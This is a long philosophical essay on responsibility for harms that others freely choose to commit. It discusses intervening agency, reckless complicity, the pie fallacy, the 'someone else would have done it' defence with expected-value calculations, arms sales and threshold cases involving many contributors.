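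Gewirth's two reasons are also weaker than they look. If a gust of wind knocks over a ladder that a builder left unsecured, the gust may be the most direct cause of the harm, but the builder is still responsible. Nor was the farmer's decision sufficient to kill his brother, since he also needed the tin of poison. We can call his act sufficient if we take the tin for granted, but we could just as well take his plans for granted and call the sale sufficient.

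In *Gewirth's absolutism*, notes for a philosophy class, Green (2007) objects more directly by asking whether the principle still gives the right result if Abrams refuses a much less important demand. Suppose the terrorists will spare the city if Abrams cancels a dinner, and he refuses because he has been looking forward to it. The terrorists still know what they are doing and still intend the deaths, so on Gewirth's principle Abrams has no moral responsibility for them. That cannot be right, and Gewirth himself says that if someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a relatively unimportant promise, breaking it is obviously right.

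He could reply that Abrams does wrong by going to dinner because he fails to save people when doing so would require almost no sacrifice, although only the terrorists are responsible for the deaths. But then the deaths count as a reason against going to dinner, despite the terrorists' free choice, so they should also count as a reason for giving in to the original demand. To justify refusing, the mother's right not to be tortured to death would have to outweigh them. Many non-utilitarians would accept this, but it is a different argument that does not need the principle of the intervening action.

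Green also asks about the opposite case, where Abrams gives in. Abrams is then the last person to act before his mother's death, and he acts knowingly, so Gewirth's wording seems to relieve the terrorists who forced him of responsibility. Hart and Honoré's version avoids this because it requires the second person to choose freely. Gewirth could add the same condition, but it would not help with the dinner, where the terrorists do choose freely. Notes from another class at Pomona College mention a further limit, which is that the principle doesn't cover natural harms. If the thousands were going to die of a disease, and Abrams could prevent it by torturing his mother, the principle would not settle whether he was responsible for letting them die. It would be odd if his mother's right were absolute when the threat came from terrorists but uncertain when it came from a disease.

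A utilitarian might still advise Abrams to refuse. Gewirth points out that people who make such threats may not keep their word, that giving in would probably lead to further demands, and that refusing leaves time to negotiate and to search for the gang. Gewirth allows Abrams to consider these likely results so long as they never override his mother's right, whereas a utilitarian would have to base the decision on them.

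### Why the law resists blaming reckless helpers

Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, gave the fullest explanation of why another person's intervening choice seems to matter. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), he asked why the law readily punishes someone who recklessly causes a death but is reluctant to punish someone who recklessly helps another person cause one, and he considered three reasons.

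A reckless helper may lack the guilt that the principal's crime requires. A person who gives a known burglar the combination to an employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers has taken a foolish risk but has not intended a theft. Kadish thinks this is a good reason not to convict the helper of burglary, but no reason to excuse a helper when the crime itself consists of recklessness. He imagines a father who gives his car keys to a son who is only learning to drive, is hopeless at it, and takes wild risks. The son kills somebody on a joyride. Like his son, the father consciously took an unjustifiable risk with other people's lives.

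The second reason is that people could not go about their ordinary business if they had to worry about every crime that somebody might commit with their help. Kadish thinks this concern is real but exaggerated. The law already expects people to judge when they are taking an unreasonable risk of causing harm directly, and he writes that "people aren't all that unpredictable." If the law blamed helpers only for consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, most of them would have little to fear. A taxi driver who vaguely suspects a passenger, for example, would not be blamed.

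That leaves an ethic of individualism and self-determination, which Kadish considers the most important reason. Individualism holds that people's freedom to act within the law should not shrink because others might commit wrongs. The idea of self-determination rests on people seeing human choices as unlike other events: human actions "cause, they are not caused." The crime is the principal's doing unless the helper intends it, in which case it is partly the helper's too.

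Kadish reports this outlook sympathetically but does not find it rationally convincing. He suspects that evolution produced it, as it may have produced the urge for retribution, and he warns that the law cannot stray too far from what most people feel. Bazargan-Forward quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called the moral importance of intervening agency "an intuition in search of a foundation." That seems a fair description of Kadish's defence, because he explains why people accept the distinction but leaves a utilitarian free to say that they are mistaken.

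### The same risk through a person or an accident

Consequentialists treat a free choice like any other link between an act and a harm, asking how probable it is given the act and how bad the result would be. Two cases from Kadish illustrate this view. In the first, the coach of a pistol team chooses a practice ground next to a footpath, and one of her students accidentally shoots a walker. In the second, the coach chooses reasonably safe ground but knows that one of her students has threatened a man who often walks there. The student sees the man and murders him. If a death was equally probable in both cases, and neither coach had a good enough reason to take the risk, a consequentialist will judge the coaches alike.

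Kadish contrasts this with a view on which murder is worse than accidental death because the act of murdering is evil apart from its result. On that view, the coach who risked a murder would be more culpable than the one who risked an accident. Some people think the student's free choice relieves the coach of responsibility, while others think it adds to her responsibility. Consequentialists avoid both conclusions because both walkers die, although they can add that a murder may frighten the neighbourhood more.

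The pesticide dealer shows how much the probabilities can explain. Suppose that one buyer in 50 tries to poison somebody and half the attempts succeed. The chance that a given sale leads to a death is

1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100.

So the dealer imposes a risk of 1% by selling a tin, while a poisoner who stirs the powder into somebody's tea imposes a risk of 50%. Because the poisoner's act is 50 times as dangerous, a utilitarian can agree with common sense that it is much worse, without giving the poisoner's free choice any weight of its own.

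The benefits differ too. A poisoning reduces well-being by 2,000 units, so the poisoner's attempt has an expected loss of 1,000 and does little good for anyone. A sale has an expected loss of only 20, and the 98% of buyers who are honest gain 10 units each, an average of 9.8 per sale. The sale is still wrong on the prospective view, but its expected net loss is 10.2 units, far less than that of the poisoner's attempt.

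This difference disappears if the dealer sells enough tins. In 50 sales, the dealer supplies on average one would-be poisoner, and the expected number of deaths is one half, the same as for a single attempt. In 5,000 sales, it is 50 deaths. The business may therefore lead to more deaths than any one customer could cause alone, even if the dealer is right to say "I'm not the one who poisons people."

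Each additional person who must choose wrongly before the harm occurs lowers the risk of a given sale. If every poisoner needed a cook's help, and one cook in ten would agree, the dealer's 1% risk would fall to 0.1%. Kadish accepts that a long enough chain of people makes the risk too small for the act to be reckless. But he denies that one intervening person is always enough, and the example of the father with the car keys seems to prove him right.

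But Kadish doubts that probabilities explain how people actually react. He describes a man who knowingly drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids, and kills somebody. The death depended on a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature that froze the road, and a hitchhiker standing on the verge. The need for all three made the death less likely in advance, yet nobody thinks this makes the driver less culpable. People seem to reduce blame only when the unlikely link is a human choice.

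A utilitarian should agree that the storm does not excuse the driver. The danger of setting out included every way he might kill somebody, and the ice and the hitchhiker were only one of them. Similarly, the dealer's 1% risk covers all possible poisoners and victims, so it is no excuse that this farmer was unlikely to murder this brother. This shows how to count the risk in both cases, but not why people treat them differently. Kadish is probably right that many people see human choices as special, but the dispute is over whether they should.

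To estimate the probability that someone will choose to do harm, a consequentialist has to consider how people respond to their circumstances. A thief who sees a padlock may go home or come back with a bolt cutter, and customers may behave differently if a dealer asks questions. But on this view, a harm counts just as much when somebody else chose it. Bernard Williams objected that this makes people far too responsible for what others do. He put the objection in terms of negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they allow as for what they do.

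### The keys and the brake

Bazargan-Forward tests the voluntary intervention principle with two cases. In Bulldozer 1, a construction worker leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight and a vandal takes it. In Bulldozer 2, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer backwards, damaging some property.

Suppose that each night there was a one in ten chance of £5,000 of damage, and that removing the keys or setting the brake would have taken a few seconds. The expected damage is £500 in both cases. A consequentialist will say that the two workers made equally bad mistakes. But if the vandal's free choice relieves the first worker of moral responsibility, he is in a much better moral position than the second, although he was just as careless and the damage to the neighbours' wall is the same.

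If somebody has to put up with a small inconvenience because of vandals, it seems reasonable for it to be the worker and not the people whose wall is in the way. Someone might defend the distinction by pointing out that the vandal had no right to take the bulldozer. It is irritating to have to lock things up because other people steal, and this complaint is close to Kadish's individualist ethic. But taking out the keys is no more trouble because it guards against a thief, and the neighbours are no more to blame for vandals than the worker is.

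Bazargan-Forward is more cautious. He notes that any kind of event, including wind, can make someone contribute to a harm against their will, so being made to contribute does not by itself make the worker's carelessness less bad. He leaves open whether another person's intervening choice might do so in some other way. He proposes that it makes the *vandal's* conduct worse, because the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the owners of the damaged property.

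The argument starts from a difference between the worker and the vandal. The worker gives the vandal an opportunity by leaving the keys, but he cannot make her take it, whereas she makes his carelessness a contribution to a theft by taking the bulldozer. Bazargan-Forward imagines the worker realising his mistake and watching on a security camera as the vandal approaches. His act is already in the past, and she is about to determine what it led to. He could fairly complain afterwards that she had made him a contributor to the theft, but she could not complain that he had made her steal.

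Becoming a contributor makes the worker accountable for the damage. Bazargan-Forward argues that we have a right that other people not use our actions to further wrongful ends we reject when this would make us liable, but not a general right that nobody do anything that makes us liable. In Bulldozer 2, the wind also makes the worker liable, but it doesn't use him for anything, so nobody has wronged him. In Bulldozer 1, the vandal commits one wrong by causing the damage and another by using the worker's actions to do it.

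Bazargan-Forward argues that the worker can still complain, even though he could have taken the keys. In a comparable case, a woman who is tired of hiding at home in a neighbourhood full of muggers goes out for ice cream, knowing that she will very probably be mugged. The fact that she could have avoided the mugging does not make it any less wrong.

A harder case is Firearm Dump. A lazy and reckless man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns out of his car window in a high-crime part of town. A criminal picks one up and murders somebody. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the murderer has wronged the man who threw away the gun. Bazargan-Forward admits that this sounds strange. He suggests that the man has a legitimate complaint, but that it would be hypocritical of him to make it because he was so careless of other people's safety. This is consistent, but it is easier to believe that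 the murderer did not wrong him.

Bazargan-Forward thinks the second wrong has practical consequences. Suppose the only way to prevent some harm is to break the principal's wrist, and protecting the victim is not quite enough to justify this. Saving the enabler from liability as well might then be enough. A utilitarian could agree up to a point, because paying compensation and feeling remorse make the enabler worse off. But Bazargan-Forward also thinks a person loses something just by becoming liable, even if there is nobody left to compensate and the person never bears any burden as a result. Utilitarians would find it hard to give that loss any weight unless it made the enabler's life worse.

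Even if the argument shows that the principal acted worse, it doesn't show that the enabler acted any better. A worker who left the keys in the ignition could accept the whole argument and demand an apology from the vandal, but would still owe the neighbours an explanation for leaving them there.

### When the enabler takes the greater risk

In the dealer case, the poisoner's act is far more dangerous than the sale. But the last person to act does not always impose the greater risk, even though the harm from earlier acts depends on that person's choice. Bazargan-Forward credits a referee with an example that shows this.

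Suppose that if a worker leaves the keys in a bulldozer, there is a 95% chance that a reckless drunk will take it and a 5% chance that a fairly careful joyrider will. The drunk would have a 95% chance of injuring somebody and the joyrider a 5% chance. Leaving the keys therefore creates a 90.25% risk of injury through the drunk (0.95 × 0.95) and a 0.25% risk through the joyrider (0.05 × 0.05), for a total of 90.5%. Bazargan-Forward's paper mistakenly gives the joyrider figure as 0.0025%.

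Suppose that the careful joyrider happens to take the bulldozer and by bad luck injures a passer-by. The joyrider imposed a 5% risk, while the worker had imposed a 90.5% risk before anyone took the keys. Bazargan-Forward infers that if what the joyrider did still seems worse than what the worker did, the difference in risk cannot be the reason. He thinks this leaves room for his own explanation, that the joyrider wronged the worker as well as the passer-by.

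A consequentialist who accepts the prospective view can say that the worker acted worse, since leaving the keys was about 18 times as dangerous. That seems right, at least if the worker knew the odds. Anyone who leaves a machine where it will almost certainly hurt somebody has done something terrible, and it is hard to see why it should matter that an unlikely person got to the keys first. Bazargan-Forward can accept the overall verdict, since he thinks a big enough difference in risk can make an enabler more accountable than a principal.

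### The pie fallacy

The voluntary intervention principle may appeal to people partly because they mistakenly treat responsibility as a pie of fixed size, in which a larger slice for one person means a smaller one for somebody else. If the vandal is fully responsible for the damage, it can then seem that no responsibility is left for the worker. Philosophers call this the pie fallacy.

It is a fallacy to treat responsibility as a fixed total that wrongdoers divide among themselves. Suppose that two men who have never met each want the same woman dead. Each slips a lethal dose of poison into her tea at the same party, and she dies. If they divided the responsibility, each would have only half as much as a man who poisoned her alone, and each of a hundred poisoners would have 1%. More plausibly, each man is as responsible as he would have been on his own, because his responsibility depends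 on what he knew, wanted and did, and the other man's behaviour doesn't change any of these.

The fallacy is tempting partly because some things that go with responsibility, such as compensation, do come in fixed amounts. If the damage to a wall comes to £5,000, the owner should not collect the full £5,000 from both the vandal and the worker, so the more one pays, the less the other owes. But how they divide the bill does not measure how badly either of them behaved.

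Rejecting the idea that responsibility is a pie to be divided does not show that enablers are as responsible as principals. A dealer usually knows less than a poisoner, takes a smaller risk, and hopes that nobody will die. These facts may well make the dealer less responsible, but the poisoner's guilt is not itself a reason to let the dealer off.

### Stringer and Omar

Blomberg uses this point to argue that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. His example uses characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person whom Omar, an armed robber, loved, and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him. In a second case,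 Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 probability of killing him.

Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally blameworthy for the killing in both cases. By "fully" blameworthy he means that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar can be fully blameworthy as well, since blame is not a fixed amount that the two must share.

The argument turns on how little anybody directly controls. When Stringer fires the gun, he directly controls only the movement of his finger. After that, a bird might fly into the path of the bullet. We still hold him responsible for the death, because he was responsible for moving his finger, and the movement caused the death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. When he talks to Omar, he directly controls only his lips, tongue and vocal cords. But he is responsible for moving them, and those movements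 also cause the death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. If the second connection is good enough to make him blameworthy with a gun, Blomberg sees no reason why it should not be good enough with a conversation. (He assumes that people can be blameworthy for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who denies this would blame Stringer only for trying, but could still treat the two cases alike.)

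One objection is that Omar's choice makes the connection between the act and the harm too fragile, since he might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Blomberg replies that fragility matters mainly because it makes results hard to foresee. A murderer who kills with an absurdly complicated machine has chosen a fragile method, but he is no less guilty if he knows it will work. Some human choices are also very reliable, and Omar's may be, given his desire for revenge.

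Another objection is that an intervening free choice breaks the moral connection between the act and the harm, as Hart and Honoré's principle implies for criminal responsibility. Blomberg changes the story so that Mouzone is innocent and Stringer frames him with fabricated evidence. Most people would blame Stringer for the killing that follows. Yet he can foresee the killing no better than when he tells the truth, and Omar still chooses to take revenge. Blomberg concludes that Omar's choice does not break the connection in either version. He allows that something like Hart and Honoré's principle may make good law, because courts often cannot find out what someone in Stringer's position foresaw.

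In the case of the fabricated evidence, a defender of Hart and Honoré can say that a deceived man is not making an informed choice, so their principle does not relieve the liar of responsibility. But Omar knows the truth in the original story, so the defender has to say that Stringer, who picked out a killer and a fact that would set him off, is not responsible for a death that went exactly as he planned. I find this very hard to accept. The principle looks more like a rough guide to cases where the first person neither wanted nor expected the harm.

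Most enablers are in those cases, and Blomberg's argument proves less about them. He thinks people who recklessly or negligently bring about somebody else's wrongdoing can be responsible for it but are less than fully blameworthy. Suppose a newspaper editor prints the truth about the murder only to inform readers, while expecting the same 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. On Blomberg's account, the editor is less to blame than Stringer. On the prospective view, the two disclosures are equally wrong if the public gains no more from the newspaper story than from Stringer's conversation. Stringer, however, wanted Mouzone dead, so he is much more likely to try again if Omar misses.

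## When someone else would have supplied the means

If a dealer refuses to sell pesticide to a farmer who wants to poison his brother, the farmer may be able to buy it from the shop across the road. The dealer then loses a sale without saving anybody. Enablers often defend themselves by saying "If I don't, someone else will." Consequentialists have more trouble dismissing this defence than most people do, because they judge an act by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

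### Why consequentialists look at the alternative

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a factory owner who releases poisonous waste into a stream. A girl in a village downstream drinks the water and dies. Consequentialists condemn the owner because the girl would have lived if he had disposed of the waste safely. Kagan points out that they ask whether things would have gone better if he had acted differently, and don't need to settle which events he, strictly speaking, caused.

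Simpler comparisons give silly results. A firefighter who saves half of a burning street leaves it worse than it was before the fire, but nobody should blame her for the lost houses. A lifeguard who rescues a swimmer a second before a colleague would have done so has not made the swimmer any safer.

The same reasoning helps the lender in Race. If the woman would otherwise have borrowed an equally fast car from a neighbour, the loan did not increase the danger to the pedestrian.

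### The shop across the road

When one buyer in 100 is a poisoner, a sale has an expected value of −10.1 units, assuming that a buyer whom the dealer turns away goes without. Suppose instead that such a buyer gets a tin elsewhere with probability *r*, which measures how replaceable the dealer is. Selling has an expected value of −10.1. Refusing has an expected value of *r* × (−10.1), because the same sale may take place in another shop. So selling changes the outcome by

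−10.1 − *r*(−10.1) = (1 − *r*)(−10.1).

If *r* is 0.9, the dealer makes things worse by 1.01 units per sale. If *r* is 1, selling and refusing have equally good outcomes, so an act utilitarian cannot call either wrong.

The value of *r* depends on how many other suppliers there are and how willing they are to sell. Suppose there are three other shops, and each would serve a given buyer with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The buyer leaves all three empty-handed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so *r* is 0.875 and the sale does an expected 1.26 units of harm. In general,

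*r* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *sₙ*),

where *s*₁ is the chance that the first shop would sell, and so on. Each extra shop makes less difference than the one before. The formula overstates *r* if the shops share a blacklist, since a buyer who fails in one will then probably fail in the rest.

Adding the dealer's profit to these figures does little to justify the sale, because a rival would profit too, and the rival's well-being counts as much as the dealer's. If each sale brings the seller 1 unit, the formula becomes (1 − *r*)(−9.1), which never rises above zero, so replaceability makes the sale less wrong but doesn't make it right.

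The dealer can change the sign of the result by using the money better than the rival would. The last column of this table shows the case where the dealer gives part of the profit to a charity, where it does 2 units more good than it would have done if the rival had kept it.

| Chance that a refused buyer gets a tin elsewhere | Effect of a sale | Effect of a sale with the donation |
| --- | --- | --- |
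| 0 | −10.10 | −8.10 |
| 0.5 | −5.05 | −3.05 |
| 0.8 | −2.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | −1.01 | +0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.00 |

With this donation, the sale does more good than harm once *r* is above about 0.8. Selling can also be better than refusing if the rival would do more harm. Suppose the rival sells a stronger poison, so that each of its sales has an expected value of −20. At *r* = 0.9, selling is better because it has an expected value of −10.1, compared with −18 for refusing.

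All of this assumes that honest buyers and poisoners are equally likely to try another shop, which may be badly wrong. Farmers who need the pesticide for their beans will drive to the next town, while somebody who wants to poison a relative after a quarrel may cool down on the way. If nine in ten honest buyers but only half of poisoners would get a tin elsewhere, selling has an expected value of −9.01 units, nearly as bad as if the dealer had no rivals. If instead 95% of poisoners but only half of honest buyers would get one elsewhere, selling has an expected value of +3.95 units, and refusing mostly inconveniences farmers. A dealer who wants to use the defence therefore has to know how likely poisoners in particular are to get the pesticide elsewhere, not just that there is another shop.

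### Whether the result refutes the theory

Many people will think a theory is flawed if it cannot fault someone for selling poison to murderers who could easily have bought it next door. In an example from Victor Tadros, which Christensen discusses in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, a soldier is about to kill a villager. He offers a traveller some jellybeans, which would otherwise go to waste, if the traveller will do the killing instead. Tadros says that accepting is surely wrong, although it leaves the villager no worse off.

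A utilitarian can cite the traveller's future nightmares, or the chance that the soldier would have changed his mind, as reasons to refuse. But if we rule these out, the utilitarian has to say that killing the villager is slightly better than refusing, because somebody gets to eat the jellybeans. Most people will reasonably count this against utilitarianism.

The example is less useful for judging dealers because, as Christensen points out, the traveller has to use the villager's death as a means of getting the jellybeans, while most arms exporters only want to be paid. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect could therefore condemn the traveller and still excuse the exporter. Christensen sketches a different complaint, that exporters treat other people's misfortune as an opportunity for gain. A funeral director also earns money from misfortune, but makes it easier to bear, unlike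 an exporter who arms a tyrant.

A more damaging objection is that two people can rely on the defence at once. Suppose a town has only two shops, both run by act utilitarians, and each owner is sure that the other will go on selling. For each of them *r* is 1, so neither does wrong by selling. Over 1,000 sales, they can expect ten poisonings and a net loss of 10,100 units, which they would avoid if both refused. Each owner is right about what difference one shop can make, but together they bring about this loss.

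Rule utilitarians can condemn both owners, since a town whose shopkeepers all accepted this excuse would do worse than one whose shopkeepers rejected it. An act utilitarian should answer that the owners overlooked an option, since either could propose that both stop selling. Even a 5% chance of success would have an expected value of 505 units over the 1,000 sales, which outweighs the awkwardness of the conversation. This is a good answer whenever the sellers can talk to each other. A seller with hundreds of anonymous competitors can't make such a proposal, and in that case the act utilitarian has to accept that refusing to sell would help nobody.

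### Careers and chains of replacements

Most of the recent debate about replaceability has been about jobs. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, describes a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world. She would save ten lives a week in that job, but such jobs attract many applicants, and if she turned it down, a slightly less efficient doctor might save nine. Taking the job would then save only one additional life a week. If she instead took a job paying $150,000 a year and gave two-thirds of her salary to the best charities, she would be doing something that hardly anyone else in that job would do.

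MacAskill extends the argument to jobs that harm people. A petrochemical company will fill its engineering posts whether or not Sophie applies, so she probably adds nothing to its emissions by working there. She may reduce them if she cares more about the climate than the engineer she displaces does. Her donations help people who would otherwise have got nothing. MacAskill concludes that it is often ethically better to take a well-paid controversial job and give the money away than to donate from a lower-paid, harmless job. In terms of the table, Sophie has a high *r* and makes a large donation.

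He does not extend this to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men, concentration camp guards and child traffickers. He thinks a decent person probably couldn't bear to do such work and that it would give philanthropy a bad name. He also accepts that some jobs would violate a person's integrity, as Bernard Williams argued about George, a chemist who morally opposes the chemical weapons that a prospective employer makes.

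80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, partly retreated from the replaceability argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It apologised for sometimes presenting the argument too simply and using it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The article's main correction is that the argument shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm."

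The article gives reasons to expect that people are less replaceable than they think. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, in which case *r* is zero. The person offered the job is also usually the best candidate, perhaps by a wide margin. That person may therefore do more good at a charity than a replacement would, but also more harm by selling more cigarettes. The article adds that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same.

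Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised what he called the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker only with the person who would otherwise have had the job. That person does something else instead, which sets off a chain of replacements. Suppose that Ann, who is out of work, takes a job in the pesticide shop that would have gone to Bill. She checks customers more carefully than he would have done and prevents one poisoning a year, which is worth 2,000 units. Bill drives a school bus instead, rather worse than Carol would have driven it, which is a loss of 300. Carol goes to work in a care home that would not have found anyone else, which is worth 500. Ann's decision is therefore worth 2,200 units, whereas comparing her only with Bill would give 2,000. Usually nobody knows the later links, so a sensible estimate will mostly cover the first one or two.

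People may also use the argument because it suits them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this danger in a 1975 paper on the claim that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it." According to notes on the paper by Pomona College (2021), he considered the worry that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with specious arguments of this kind, and the possible remedy of letting only a few people know the idea. That remedy would not work now, because the excuse is already widely known. It seems better to ask people who use it for their estimate of *r* and how they arrived at it.

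### When the replacement would do worse

The defence is strongest when refusing would hand the work to somebody more harmful, a situation known as the moral problem of worse actors. Around 2000, the Canadian company Talisman owned part of an oil project in Sudan that helped fund the government's side of a civil war. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its share to ONGC, an Indian company over which they had much less influence. If ONGC also took less care of the people living near the oilfields, Talisman's departure may have made them worse off. The campaigners could reply that driving out one company deters others, but this works only on companies that care about bad publicity.

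MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money from them to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for this. It would be odd to say he should have avoided complicity by leaving the factories to a more efficient Nazi.

Critics of utilitarianism can choose numbers that make its verdict look monstrous. Suppose an officer's superiors order him to massacre a thousand villagers. If he refuses, his deputy will kill the same thousand and also break someone else's finger. An act utilitarian who accepts these facts has to tell the officer to lead the massacre. In practice, refusing might cause delay, give the villagers time to run, or inspire the soldiers to disobey. Any of these would matter far more than a finger, so a utilitarian officer would have very good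 reasons to refuse. But these are reasons to doubt the facts in the story, and the critic thinks the officer should refuse even if the facts are as described.

Some philosophers take the middle position that a person may step in to keep out a worse actor if the difference is large enough. They think doing so is still objectionable and leaves the person with further duties, such as condemning the practice publicly, compensating its victims and working for laws that would stop anyone from taking part. Utilitarians can recommend the same actions, but only when they would do some good, and not as a way of making up for a wrong.

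### Selling arms

In September 2014, the Hong Kong police used tear gas against peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British firm had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" because Hong Kong could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this defence the inconsequence argument and thinks consequentialists can answer it without giving up consequentialism.

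One answer, which Christensen gives in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, is that a new seller increases competition, which lowers prices and lets an oppressive regime afford more weapons. Suppose a regime has £10 million to spend on rifles. At £1,000 each it can buy 10,000, but if a new supplier brings the price down to £900 it can buy about 11,100. The new supplier has enabled the regime to buy about 1,100 more rifles, even though every supplier can truthfully say that the regime would have found another seller for any particular rifle. Christensen admits that cheaper weapons also reduce the income of other oppressive states that export arms, which counts in favour of competing with them.

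Some suppliers also sell better weapons than their rivals, and Christensen thinks this is certainly true of the United States. A government that sells to a regime also gives up any chance of persuading other governments not to, just as the shopkeeper does with the shop across the road, though much more is at stake here.

These points make it hard for an exporter to know that *r* is close to 1. For *r* to be close to 1, other suppliers must have the right quantities at the right time and price, and their governments must be willing to license the sale. Christensen notes that Britain has sometimes issued open licences that put no limit on the quantity sold. A government that doesn't know how much it has allowed firms to sell can hardly know that the sales made no difference.

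Christensen's most original answer would apply even if a sale added nothing to the violence. When a foreign government arms a regime, the regime's victims can reasonably conclude that the government does not care what happens to them, and this insult makes their lives worse. Christensen calls this an expressed harm. Because the harm depends on how the victims see the sale, a government can inflict it even if it sells only when it expects to make no difference to the violence.

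The defence that someone else would have made the sale may cover the insult of selling, because another seller would have insulted the victims just as much. But governments also make offers and invite regimes to arms fairs, and Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, stresses that these do not replace one another as sales do. If five governments offer tear gas to the same police force, only one of them may make the sale, but all five have insulted the protesters. Each offer therefore adds to the harm, whereas the gas would do the same harm whichever government sold it.

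A utilitarian should count this effect, though it is probably small. A protester with burning eyes has more urgent worries than Britain's opinion of her, and a fifth offer is unlikely to hurt as much as the first. Christensen's argument relies heavily on the assumption that the sale does no good that could outweigh the insult. If the sale keeps some people in work, a utilitarian would have to weigh the insult against that. A government could also avoid giving offence by selling in secret. Christensen replies that there are strong independent reasons for openness, such as preventing corruption. That is true, but it does not show that a secret sale would insult anyone.

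An exporter who really expected to make no difference could share the proceeds with the victims. Christensen imagines Britain donating a sizeable share of the tear-gas money to Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. This would resemble the dealer's donation in the table, and it might also convince the protesters that Britain cared about them. Christensen doubts that any government would do it.

### Harms that take many hands

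An act can seem to make no difference because it was replaceable, or because it was one of several acts that were each sufficient for the harm. The two men who each put a lethal dose of poison into the same woman's tea are an example of the second kind. If either had stayed at home, she would still have died, so it is hard to say what either did wrong on the actual-results standard. The prospective view gives a better answer. Neither man knew about the other, so given what he knew, each was doing something that would very probably kill a woman who would otherwise live.

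In other cases, many people contribute and each contribution looks too small to matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), another set of class notes on Glover's paper, explains his example of 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 villagers each have 100 baked beans for lunch. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would obviously do harm. Instead, every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the bandits leave with all 10,000 beans and the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that when harm builds up gradually like this, we should treat each person as having done a fraction of it rather than none. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

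Glover limits the principle to gradual harms. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it would be a mistake to divide every shared result this way. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share, you would save 25 people by joining and ten by leaving, so you should join. But then the ten others would die needlessly. Kagan rejects shares for a similar reason, arguing that a person's share of a group's results doesn't show what that person's own act changed.

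Kagan also considers the idea, which Parfit discussed, that groups have duties of their own. A country's polluting factories may together have a duty to stop even if no single factory makes anyone ill. He finds it unclear what this implies for a single factory owner, who is not the group, and what the owner should do if the group's duty conflicts with their individual duty. For example, the two utilitarian shopkeepers together ought to stop selling, but if only one refuses to sell, the group has still not stopped.

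Kagan prefers to argue that the individual act does make an expected difference. Suppose that a militia attacks another village each time it has collected 100 more rifles, that each attack costs 200,000 units of well-being, and that the militia buys its rifles one at a time from different sellers. Ninety-nine sales out of 100 trigger nothing. But a seller who has no idea how many rifles the militia already has faces a 1 in 100 chance of supplying the one that triggers an attack. The expected harm of a sale is

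1/100 × 200,000 = 2,000 units,

which is the same as if every rifle did an equal part of the damage. The size of the threshold drops out. If the militia needed 1,000 rifles for an attack ten times as bad, the expected harm would still be 2,000.

Utilitarians usually make this argument about meat. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes a calculation by Norcross, who supposes that each American eats 25 chickens a year and that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, or 25 birds on average.

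Budolfson denies that the expected effect of one act must equal the average effect. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But someone who knows Richard's sales figures can be almost certain that sales will stay well short of 18,000, so buying a shirt has practically no expected effect on how many he prints. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are often like this because they have waste and spare stock.

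He is right that the average is only a starting point. If the rifle seller knows that the militia has about 150 rifles, one more will almost certainly not trigger the next attack. But knowledge can also raise the expected harm. If the seller knows only that the militia has between 190 and 199 rifles, with each number equally likely, the chance of triggering an attack rises to one in ten and the expected harm to 20,000 units. The average is the right estimate for a seller who has no idea how close the militia is to the threshold, and few dealers know how many rifles a militia has.

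*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* distinguishes cases like the militia's, in which a person has a tiny chance of making a big difference, from cases in which the difference would be tiny at most. Budolfson's argument about spare stock concerns the first kind. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that the strongest reasons for an individual not to bother are equally reasons for the group not to bother, so what each person should do does not really conflict with what all of them should do. If the militia has 150 rifles, 40 sellers who refuse together will not prevent an attack either, unless other sales bring the militia close to the threshold of 200. In that case, each seller should have taken the threshold seriously from the start.

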